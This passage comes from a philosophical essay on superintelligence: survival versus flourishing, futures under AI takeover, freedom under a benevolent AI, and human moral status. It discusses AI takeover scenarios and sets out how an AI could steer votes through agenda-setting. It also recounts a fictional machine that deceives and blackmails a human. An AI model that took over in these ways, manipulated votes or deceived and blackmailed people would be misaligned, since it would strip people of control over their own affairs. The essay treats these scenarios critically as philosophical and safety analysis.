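The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. With S at 99% and F at 1%, it is nearly 10,000. But someone who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving, and expects 10% of the possible value if it does, gets a ratio of about 0.5, which makes survival the bigger problem. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely, a group that would include Yudkowsky and Soares.

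The ratio compares how much there is to gain, but not how hard the gains are to get. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, because nobody knows whether people today can do much to improve the distant future. He replies that few people have tried. Most people badly want to avoid dying, and Forethought estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Hardly anyone is as keen to prevent a subtle moral mistake several thousand years from now.

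MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which safety costs too much. Terrorists have weapons that create a 1% chance of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, because it would control people more and leave less room for different ways of life. If the future without this government would be worth 1, the comparison is:

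- without the government: 0.99 × 1.00 = 0.99
- with the government: 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government makes humanity safer but the future worse on average. A superintelligent guardian that protected people by supervising everything they did could involve the same trade-off. The calculation leaves out the interests of people now alive, many of whom would give up more than 5% of the distant future's value to avoid a 1% chance that they and their children would be killed. MacAskill doesn't deny that these interests matter, but his model covers only the long-term future.

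MacAskill also counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to Survive, even if people stay alive. Forethought says explicitly that this includes a valueless superintelligence taking control without killing everyone. By this definition, the hundred billion happy people in Clippy's solar system have not Survived. Greenblatt estimated a 75% chance that some humans would outlive an AI takeover. If the AIs then did nothing worthwhile with the universe, MacAskill's model would put nearly all of those cases in the same category as extinction.

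A note in MacAskill's collected series *Better Futures* (2025) defines Surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value. By that definition, humans who lost all power to AIs might still count as having Survived, provided the AIs went on to create something valuable. Surviving in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that people will be alive, or that they would want to be.

### Why near-best futures might be rare

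MacAskill's low figure for Flourishing rests partly on an argument that near-best futures are a narrow target. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least 50%. The paper measures value by gambles, so a future is worth less than 50% if a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction is better than having that future for certain.

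Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. A religious conservative or a socialist might name a different disaster, but would agree that the world falls far short of what it could be. A rich and contented future society might also be making a terrible mistake without seeing it.

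They then imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and nature is thriving. Such a society might own digital minds and treat them much worse than it should. Or it might give them the vote and soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if there is something especially valuable about human values. It might also have the wrong number of people. Compare two populations, using made-up units of well-being:

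| | Number of people | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small population | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| Large population | 1,000 billion | 2 | 2,000 billion |

If only total well-being matters, the large population is twice as good. But some philosophers think a life adds value only if its well-being is above a critical level. If that level is 5, the small population is worth 10 billion × 95, or 950 billion. The large one is worth 1,000 billion × −3, or −3,000 billion, so it would be better if none of those people existed. A society that chose either population could lose most of the value it might have had, and its members might never find out.

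Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future comes from multiplying factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity rather than adding them. A society that scores 0.9 on each of five factors has an overall score of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the overall score falls to 0.07, although the average of the five is still 0.74. They compare such a society to a person who has good friends, enough money and a job she enjoys, but also severe depression.

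In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the best feasible future, defined as the 99.9th percentile, scores about 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, which is 7% as good. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half as high as the best.

### Could value have a ceiling?

Near-best futures would be much easier to reach if value had an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it rates few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it rates many that way. A view is fussy if it holds that doubling the amount of a good thing doubles its value. On such a view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

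Putting a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little difference in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity could change the total only slightly, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The ceiling would have to apply to what humanity itself adds. For example, let x be the number of star systems full of happy people, and let their value be:

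f(x) = x / (x + 1)

One happy star system is worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and the total never reaches 1, however many there are. Clippy's solar system would therefore already be at least half as good as any possible future.

The trouble comes when some star systems are miserable. Suppose there are ten happy ones and one that is equally miserable. You could work out the value of the happiness and the misery separately and then subtract:

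f(10) − f(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41

Or you could cancel the miserable system against a happy one first:

f(10 − 1) = f(9) = 0.90

Counting happiness and misery separately makes the view very fussy about misery. If all 10²² star systems were happy except one, the future would still be worth only about 0.5. Cancelling misery against happiness first avoids this, but has another strange result. If a million happy galaxies cancelled out a million miserable ones, adding one happy star system would raise the value of the whole future from 0 to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are possible but hard to defend.

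Fussy views have strange results too. If value adds up, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Almost nobody would take that gamble. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that intuition favours the guaranteed utopia even over a 10% chance of the best future, but they think intuition is mistaken. Since they define value by gambles, preferring the guaranteed utopia to that 10% chance means valuing it at more than 10% of the best future, which directly contradicts their conclusion. How much this intuition should count depends on whether people can sensibly imagine billions of galaxies. They probably can't, which is a reason to distrust the theories as well as the intuition.

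### Other doubts about the narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, but MacAskill has since become less sure of this step. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about a strong version of the claim, that the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as almost all other likely uses. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences might be far better than the rest. But most people would probably not give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years of feeling nothing much. For that exchange to be fair, each of the three days would have to be about 1,200 times as good as each of the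 days given up.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that almost no way of arranging matter produces a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. Similarly, people who want good lives will not choose at random among all possible lives. A typical future could therefore be worth 30% of the best rather than 0.03%. That would still fall below the 50% mark, so near-best futures could still be rare.

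The toy model is open to other objections. As *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* observes, multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, but a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. Including such futures would not make near-best ones more common, but it would weaken the case for putting survival above everything else. The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about freedom may well think carefully about digital minds too. If a society always got the same score on all five factors, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best, instead of 1.5%.

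Even if few possible futures are good, reaching one is hard only when nobody is aiming for it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They also doubt that most people will make such an effort, but that is a separate argument about what people will want.

In the discussion thread, a reader asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss. He compared society to a ship on uncharted seas, and thought improving the ship made more sense than heading for a single distant island. Moorhouse was sympathetic. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will usually involve the same actions, such as preventing a few people from seizing all the power. But the two approaches might conflict, since the best route to a fairly good society could lead away from the best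 one.

Moorhouse also warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value as barren. The joy and friendship in it would be just as real. This is the main reason not to judge people's safety by the cosmic scale alone. An AI could care deeply about human welfare, give everyone a wonderful life and still miss nearly all the possible value, for example by leaving the other galaxies empty.

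### Six ways to stay alive

The human scale has its own difficulties, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Others think a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. On an objective-list view, knowledge, friendship, the appreciation of beauty and other such things are also good for people in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that these views mostly agree today, since health, money and education help on all three. A superintelligence could make lives go well on one view but not the others, by drugging people into bliss or changing their desires until they wanted whatever they already had.

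The table applies the three views to six futures in which an AI has far more power than people. In the first, the AI keeps only records of people's brains. In the second, it keeps people as livestock because they are useful to it. In the third, it keeps them in a zoo because it likes having humans around. In the fourth, it leaves them alone on a reservation, which could be part or all of Earth. In the fifth, people are comfortable dependants who get everything they need from the AI but decide nothing important. In the sixth, people govern themselves and own a small share of the universe's resources.

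| Future | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Objective goods | Worse than death? | Must the AI care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain records | None | Almost none | None | No, but no better | No. Curiosity or a buyer is enough |
| Livestock | Fair to terrible | Few | Few | Often | No. It only needs a use for people |
| Zoo | Fair to terrible | Food and company, but not freedom | Some friendship, little achievement | Sometimes | About having humans, but not about their welfare |
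| Reservation | Much as today | Much as today, except hopes that reach beyond it | Much as today | Rarely | No, if it respects boundaries or somebody pays it. Otherwise, slightly about keeping humans alive |
| Comfortable dependants | High | Most, except the wish to run things | Friendship and beauty, less achievement | No | About people's welfare, unless it obeys somebody who does |
| Self-governing people | Probably high | Most | Plenty | No | Not necessarily, but it must reliably respect their rights and their share |

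These are rough judgements about typical cases. If somebody later runs a stored record as a conscious mind, that mind could live in any of the other five ways.

Hedonists consider a life worse than death if its future suffering outweighs its future pleasure. Desire theorists consider it worse if the person, fully understanding her situation, would rather die. On an objective-list view, pain and humiliation can outweigh whatever friendship or knowledge remains. Humans kept as livestock by an AI could easily meet all three tests if it treated them as people treat many laying hens. An AI that bred people to be content in their pens might solve the problem as hedonists see it, but leave those people with almost nothing on the objective list.

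A zoo could be even worse than a farm. A farmer slaughters animals too sick to be useful, which ends their suffering, but an AI that valued only the number of living humans would have a reason to keep people alive in unbearable pain. A larger zoo of this kind would be worse, and MacAskill and Assadi think there is no limit to how bad a future could become this way. MacAskill guesses that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness, so a fairly small number of such lives could outweigh a large number of pleasant ones. An AI that cared slightly about human existence but not at all about human welfare could therefore be more dangerous than an indifferent one.

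Life on a reservation could be as good as life today, but no better protected. People would still have their families, work and quarrels, and they would still die of diseases the AI could cure and famines it could relieve.

The comfortable dependants would have food, medicine and plenty of time for friends. Hedonists might think their lives were nearly perfect. The other two views give more reason for regret, because many people want to run their own affairs and achieve something difficult. It is also unclear whether a kind AI could leave them free. They would have no other way to make it look after them, so they would depend on it continuing to care about them or to obey somebody who did.

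Only the self-governing people would have a good future in the sense used here, and only if their position were secure. An AI could give them this without caring about them if it strictly respected boundaries that left them a generous share of resources. An AI that cared about their welfare might be less willing to let them govern themselves if it thought they would do it badly. But if an AI respected their rights only because that was profitable, they would be secure only as long as it stayed profitable, like the dairy farmer's cows.

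These futures differ very little on the cosmic scale. If the self-governing people owned a whole galaxy, they would have one part in 20 billion of everything within reach, and Clippy would turn the rest into paperclips. Under MacAskill's model, that would count as a failure to Survive, as would the brain records.

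## Would a caring but all-powerful AI leave humans free?

The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligence would make people unfree even if it were devoted to them. He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who told *Life* magazine in 1970 that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," Minsky added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." If Sparrow is right, people looked after by the motherly AI that Hinton wants would be comfortable but would still have lost something important.

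### Freedom as having no master

The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Cicero, who praised liberty as the sweetest of things, owned a secretary called Tiro. He wrote Tiro affectionate letters, worried about his health and trusted him with his papers, but he could also have sold Tiro or had him whipped.

Sparrow relies on the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that someone in Tiro's position is unfree however kind his master is. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

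Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts it as interference to remove an option, make it more burdensome, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The choices that matter most are those people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to meet and how to run their own affairs. If an employer can sack a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, she speaks without interference but only with his permission.

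Power is arbitrary when nothing reliably controls it, even if its use is predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids more and more punishments. His life improves, but he is no freer, because the master can still do as he pleases. On a procedural account, effective rules that everyone knows are enough to control power, while on a democratic account the people subject to it must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep Andrea from drinking, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

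Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone who has power to interfere in their lives. Sparrow treats this mainly as a test of whether people feel dominated. Pettit ties it less closely to feelings, since a woman may discover only years later that somebody had power over her, and a timid man may fear people who have no power over him. A contented pet can therefore fail the test. People can pass it without complete legal protection, because Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of losing others' respect, may be enough to stop the rich from misusing some of their power.

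### Why kindness would not be enough

Sparrow applies this account to a "friendly" superintelligence, one that takes people's interests into account. His reasoning is roughly:

1. The AI could interfere in any choice people make.
2. People could not check its power or remove it.
3. Power that people cannot check is arbitrary, even if its owner is kind.
4. Anyone living under arbitrary power is unfree.
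5. People should want to be free.

He concludes that people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, friendly or not.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it interfered only in their interests, since a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. Sparrow sees some merit in the reply that the AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, much as civil servants carry out an elected government's policies, but thinks this is not enough. A democratic government has to give its citizens reasons they accept, and if it fails they can ultimately overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen just as attentively, but it could stop whenever it wanted.

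Sparrow expects people to pander to such an AI, as dogs and cats please their owners to get food, and to struggle to make plans because they worry how it will react. This prediction is doubtful if the AI has treated everyone well for generations, but his main point doesn't depend on it, because he thinks people would be unfree even if they never felt afraid.

Part of the worry is simply that the AI's kindness might not last. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that it would stop caring, the chance of this happening during an 80-year life would be:

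1 − 0.999^80 ≈ 8%

Some critics think "domination" is just an obscure word for this kind of insecurity. Pettit disagrees because he thinks a master still dominates people even if his good temper is exceptionally reliable. According to the encyclopedia, Pettit's theory recommends reducing masters' power rather than improving their character. By that standard, training an AI to care about people would make them safer but no freer.

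On the competing "pure negative" view of freedom, which the political theorist Moen describes, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, even if somebody has the power to. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend such a view, can still call a kind master's slave unfree, because the master would punish him if he stopped being deferential. Likewise, people would be unfree to build a rival AI if the superintelligence would stop them. If it would never stop them from doing anything, they would be as free on this view as if it didn't exist, but Pettit would still say they had a master.

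The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper objection is to being someone's inferior. As Pettit explains this view, inferiority arises only between natural persons who have a relationship, and the stronger person can presumably end the inferiority by refusing to use or endorse his power. An AI is not a natural person, so living under one might be no more degrading than living under a volcano. That comparison is much weaker, though, for an AI that talks to people, makes them promises and forgives them.

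### Would a good God be a master too?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares superintelligence to a flight. People board planes that might crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everybody survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that people would want to be "the family pet". If he is right, the odds of surviving superintelligence still matter, but if Sparrow is right, there is no reason to build it even if everyone would survive. This assumes that superintelligence can be avoided. Someone who expected others to build it anyway might reasonably prefer being a pet to being dead.

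Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God, by which he means an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent, not the God of any particular religion. God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could vote God out or face God as an equal. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would Sparrow's benevolent dictator. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people should hope that no such God exists, but many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that one does.

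Some people would accept this conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. People who would welcome God still have a reason to be warier of AI. Luck's God is good by definition, while a company would have to make its AI good and could be mistaken about whether it had succeeded. But that risk doesn't show that a perfectly good AI would leave people free.

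Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might well dominate people, but questions whether they should want to be completely free. He imagines that technology makes humanity so decadent and fearful that people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that can never act against human interests would let them destroy or dominate all other sentient life, while one that can overrule them would prevent the attack, which is clearly better. Luck therefore thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, as much as they can have while somebody could still overrule them for the right reasons.

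Luck finds support in parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents must have some power over their children that nobody fully checks, because removing it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck's ideal AI would likewise tolerate some bad behavior. It would let a parent scold a child slightly too harshly but stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

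He concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the reason would not be that people had less freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent. He isn't particularly confident that it would be that kind of agent.

This conclusion goes further than his examples support. They show that freedom can be worth giving up, but not that giving it up is no loss. According to the encyclopedia, laws on children's rights improved family life by limiting what parents could do, without ending parental care. Similarly, a good AI would be better still if people had some check on it, unless the check stopped it from doing good. In Luck's story a human check would do that, because the humans would use it to protect their war. But the aliens are also subject to human power, so on the democratic account they should share control of that power. An AI that answered to both humans and aliens might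 prevent the war without dominating either group.

### An AI that cannot want to harm anyone

An AI that valued people's freedom might not want to be their master. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a test that an AI would pass only if it recognised the danger of "domesticating" humans, for example by manipulating their preferences, and actively avoided it. But restraint that the AI could abandon at any time would not satisfy Pettit. When Cicero freed Tiro in 53 BC, Roman law made Tiro a citizen and protected him even from Cicero. A superintelligence with nobody above it could not give people that kind of legal protection from itself.

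The makers of an all-powerful AI could try to make it incapable of wanting to act against human interests. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve freedom if it worked, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a machine with fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Sparrow's stronger objection is that a permanently fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong.

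An AI that could not want to harm people might still want to protect them from themselves. In recent decades, about one in a hundred people attempting Everest for the first time have died there, and an AI that cared about climbers might close the mountain. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to want to overrule them about risks that are theirs to take. Someone would also need to be able to change this limit if it turned out to be badly drawn. Otherwise, people would have to live with an AI whose desires their great-grandparents had fixed forever.

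### An AI that acts only on human votes

Suppose an AI does only what people vote for. Sparrow's objection still applies if the AI could ignore a vote but chooses not to. If it cannot ignore votes, it is a tool, and the voters hold the power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues similarly that when an AI's built-in rules coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever chose the rules. A 51% majority could order the AI to take the homes of the other 49%. To prevent this, Pettit would want citizens to share control equally and to have effective ways of contesting decisions, such as going to court.

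The AI might also rule through the ballot. Suppose three equally large groups rank three plans for a valley:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Park | Reservoir | Houses |
| Group B | Reservoir | Houses | Park |
| Group C | Houses | Park | Reservoir |

Two groups out of three prefer the park to the reservoir, two prefer the reservoir to houses, and two prefer houses to the park. If the AI wants houses, it can first hold a vote between the park and the reservoir. The park wins, and then loses to houses. In the same way, the AI can get the park by starting with the reservoir against houses, or the reservoir by starting with houses against the park. It obeys every vote and always gets what it wants. Pettit mentions agenda-setting as one way to remove people's options.

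People could set the agenda themselves, but they would still have to understand the proposals. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people can't use it. Central banks have a lot of independence, but legislators can see what happens to inflation and change a bank's mandate. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to tell which decisions to contest. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution, but Rost points out that no reform would remove a gap in ability. He thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that superintelligence would require new theory.

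Rost may underestimate how much people can judge by results. Patients choose surgeons without understanding surgery, and voters can tell whether their water is clean. Judging by results works less well when the results take decades to appear, or when people can measure them only with the AI's help.

### The humans of the Culture

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats of the Culture, a civilisation of trillions. Its human citizens live for centuries without money, poverty or any need to work. They can leave the Culture, and when it goes to war, some of those who object break away.

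The Minds are benevolent, but people in the Culture are not safe from interference. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine helps Gurgeh, a champion games player, to cheat, then uses the evidence to blackmail him. This pushes him into accepting a dangerous mission abroad. The machine was secretly working for the agents who wanted to send him. Gurgeh comes home safely, and the mission helps bring down a cruel empire. But Pettit would still count both the threat and the deception as interference, and Gurgeh had no way to check either.

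The Minds restrain each other. They have a strong convention against reading people's thoughts without permission, and in *Excession* (1996) other ships shun one that breaks it. On the procedural account of arbitrary power, such a convention could make people freer if the Minds reliably enforced it. On the democratic account, it would do so only if the humans could make the Minds keep to it. Dog owners may likewise shun a neighbour who kicks his dog, which helps the dog without giving it any say in how it is treated.

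The appeal of life in the Culture is weak evidence that Pettit's kind of freedom isn't worth much, because Banks can assure his readers that the Minds are nearly always kind. People living under a real superintelligence could judge its kindness only by its past conduct and what it told them.

### Badly treated, unfree or idle

People in the Culture could spend centuries on games and parties. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher worries about this kind of life, and his argument doesn't require a superintelligence. He distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can be helped or harmed but don't set their own moral goals. Adults are both, while babies are mostly patients. He thinks people's capacity for agency could weaken from disuse, though he doesn't claim that robots would take it away. He illustrates this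 with the film *Wall-E*, in which robots that seem to care about their human passengers carry them around in motorised chairs and feed them junk food.

He sees the same tendency in three areas. Machines may take over most jobs, and a basic income would replace the wages but not the experience of providing for others. In government, an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flagged them for possible fraud, without understanding why, is little more than a "rubber stamp". People who vote on AI proposals they can't understand could end up in the same position. In private life, software already helps people choose partners and reminds them to exercise, so even there they may make fewer decisions for themselves.

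Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher makes two assumptions. The first is that AIs will be friendly, since hostile ones would provoke people into resisting. This objection doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people. The second is that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on AI too much. Against the second assumption, Chan cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives.

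But people usually come to rely on machines gradually, without facing a choice like Nozick's. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. They retested only 13 drivers three years later, but the heavier users' memory had declined more, though none of them had decided to become worse at finding their way.

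Being provided for doesn't make everyone passive, though. Charles Darwin lived largely on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles. People still work hard at chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chess gives little scope for moral agency, but raising children and looking after friends give plenty, and many people would want to do these themselves even if an AI could do them better.

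A person can be idle, unfree or badly treated without having the other two problems. Cicero seems to have treated his slave Tiro well, and Tiro was always busy, but he was not free. An heir in a democracy can be free and well treated but idle, letting other people run his life. A woman with a busy job may have an unkind husband whom she is free to leave.

A caring AI would not treat people badly, but its care would not give them a check on its power. It might also make them idler, because it would keep offering to help. The AI could hold back, as parents do when they let a child spend five minutes tying her own shoes. But if it did this to adults who hadn't asked it to, it would be deciding what was good for them, which would make them less free. People could instead tell the AI which things not to help with, as Andrea told Bob to keep her keys. They would then have things to do and still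 be free, as long as they could reverse the instruction.

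## Would humans still count as persons beside far more capable minds?

Having moral status is different from getting other people to recognise it. Cicero's slave Tiro was the same man before and after he became a citizen. If Cicero had whipped him the week before freeing him, Tiro would have had as good a reason to complain as any citizen, even if no Roman court would have heard his complaint.

Philosophers often use "person" to mean a being with full moral status, which most people now think every adult human has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this status mainly involves a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and treat it fairly. These reasons apply to every moral agent, anyone who can understand moral reasons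 and act on them. The encyclopedia gives the example of an intelligent Martian, and a superintelligence might be another.

An AI that ignored human welfare would therefore not lower anyone's status as a person. If it was a moral agent and killed people to clear land for a power station, it would wrong them, just as slave traders wronged the captives they listed as cargo. If it wasn't a moral agent, it would kill them without wronging them, as a flood does, and only its makers could have wronged them.

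Good treatment doesn't prove that an AI recognises humans as persons. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought animals had no moral status, but he opposed cruelty to them because it might make people crueller to each other. An AI might likewise treat humans as persons only because someone pays it to.

### Where human status might come from

On a threshold account, everyone with enough of some capacity has full moral status, and having more of it makes no difference. For Kant the capacity was autonomy, the ability to set goals for oneself by reasoning. Rawls compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even if some are nearer the centre. On this account, humans would keep their full moral status even if a superintelligence had far more of the capacity than they do.

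But if the ability to set goals is so important, it is odd that being much better at it should make no difference. The philosopher Richard Arneson raises this objection by imagining a being that can set only a few simple goals in its whole life. Defenders of a threshold also have to explain why it lies at one level and not another. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* examines this problem. A superintelligence could agree that there is a threshold but place it well above humans.

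On a scalar account, status rises with mental capacity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan would multiply the importance of a being's interests by its status. Suppose a human has a status of 1 and a superintelligence has a status of 1,000. A man's broken leg is 500 units bad for him, and some small annoyance is 1 unit bad for the AI:

- the man's leg: 500 × 1 = 500
- the AI's annoyance: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

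Sparing the AI the annoyance would then matter twice as much as sparing the man the broken leg. The numbers are invented, but any scale that keeps rising will produce cases like this. Such a scale also implies that cleverer people have a stronger right not to be killed than less clever ones, which hardly anyone believes.

Babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities are a difficulty for both accounts. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody would allow them to kill a human whose mental abilities were no greater than the chimpanzee's. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. If people defend the first belief by pointing to the chimpanzee's limited mind, a superintelligence could make the same argument about humans.

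Membership accounts avoid the difficulty about babies by basing status on belonging to the human species or on relationships with other people. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay defends a relational account against McMahan. What membership implies for humans beside a superintelligence depends on who has to respect it. If being human gives someone a status every moral agent should recognise, the AI's abilities are irrelevant. But membership might only give humans a reason to favour each other, as members of a family do.

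Bernard Williams took roughly this second position in *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that humans have any special importance to the universe, but thought they could still be loyal to one another. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decide that things would go better without humans, and suggested that a human tempted to agree should ask which side he is on. That is a good answer for a human, but it gives an AI no reason to spare anyone unless the AI also sees itself as part of a community that includes humans.

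### Could there be beings above persons?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick described a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, people may sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss, but may not sacrifice a person for anyone else's benefit. He then asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to humans as humans usually think they stand to animals.

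He then imagined three ranks. Nobody may sacrifice a being of the highest rank for another's sake. Others may sacrifice a being of the middle rank, but only for beings above it. They may sacrifice a being of the lowest rank for its equals as well. People assume they have the highest rank and animals the lowest. But if humans had the middle rank and had never met anything above them, they would not have noticed the difference.

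Nozick imagines aliens who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development known to human psychologists, then through fourteen more that they can't explain to us. They report that, from the final stage, they can see that sacrificing humans is permissible. Nozick points out that a later stage isn't always an improvement, since senility is also a late stage.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against the idea that some beings could have a higher moral status than persons. He assumes that everyone with the traits that make someone a person has the same moral status. If drugs or implants made a woman ten times better at reasoning, she would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with stronger rights. Buchanan also sees it as significant that nobody can say what a being would need to rank above persons.

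McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so a being could have a higher moral status than a person even if persons are already inviolable. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person when that is the only way to save 10,000 others. It might still be impermissible to kill a more inviolable being to save the same 10,000 people.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, also thinks higher beings are possible and calls them "post-persons". He compares personhood to an intermediate Spanish class. Its students vary a lot, and small improvements don't move anyone up, but there is still an advanced class. Agar argues that if the higher rank depends on a way of thinking, humans shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, because anyone who truly understood it could think that way and would already be a post-person.

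His positive argument is an induction. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and there is no limit to how much reasoning can improve, so he thinks it unlikely that the ranks stop at persons. This is weak evidence, because without rocks, which have no status at all, the induction rests on only two examples, and humans drew the line between those two in their own favour.

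Agar worries about how post-persons might treat humans, even if the post-persons never did anything wrong. Scientists run painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and many people consider this permissible because monkeys have a lower status. By the same reasoning, post-persons might permissibly experiment on humans, who would make good subjects if they were closely related to post-persons. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities". *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a milder possibility, in which superior beings run politics in ways humans can't follow, just as children can't follow adult politics. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons.

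Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that Agar draws the wrong lesson from how people treat monkeys. People often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Douglas instead compares the post-persons' world to one in which people did to animals only what morality allows, and perhaps owed them compensation for any harm. Animals in that world might be no worse off for having humans around.

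Douglas adds that the lives of post-persons might be so rich that creating them would be right even if it left humans worse off. He imagines a god deciding whether to add people to a world of animals, knowing that the animals will suffer as a result, and doubts that adding them would be wrong. Humans are in the animals' position in this example, so it offers little comfort to a human worried about superintelligence.

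If Agar is right, a superintelligence could always act morally and still endanger humans. However, he and Buchanan were discussing enhanced humans, who would presumably be conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the way that matters. If moral status requires consciousness, a superintelligence without it could have a lower status than a sheep, despite being far cleverer than any human.

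This is also a problem for people who would welcome humanity's replacement by something smarter. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans replaced earlier species. Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they would be glad to see strange new minds flourish, but expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave the galaxies lifeless. Their reply doesn't require humans to have a higher status than other minds.

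### Equals who need the resources more

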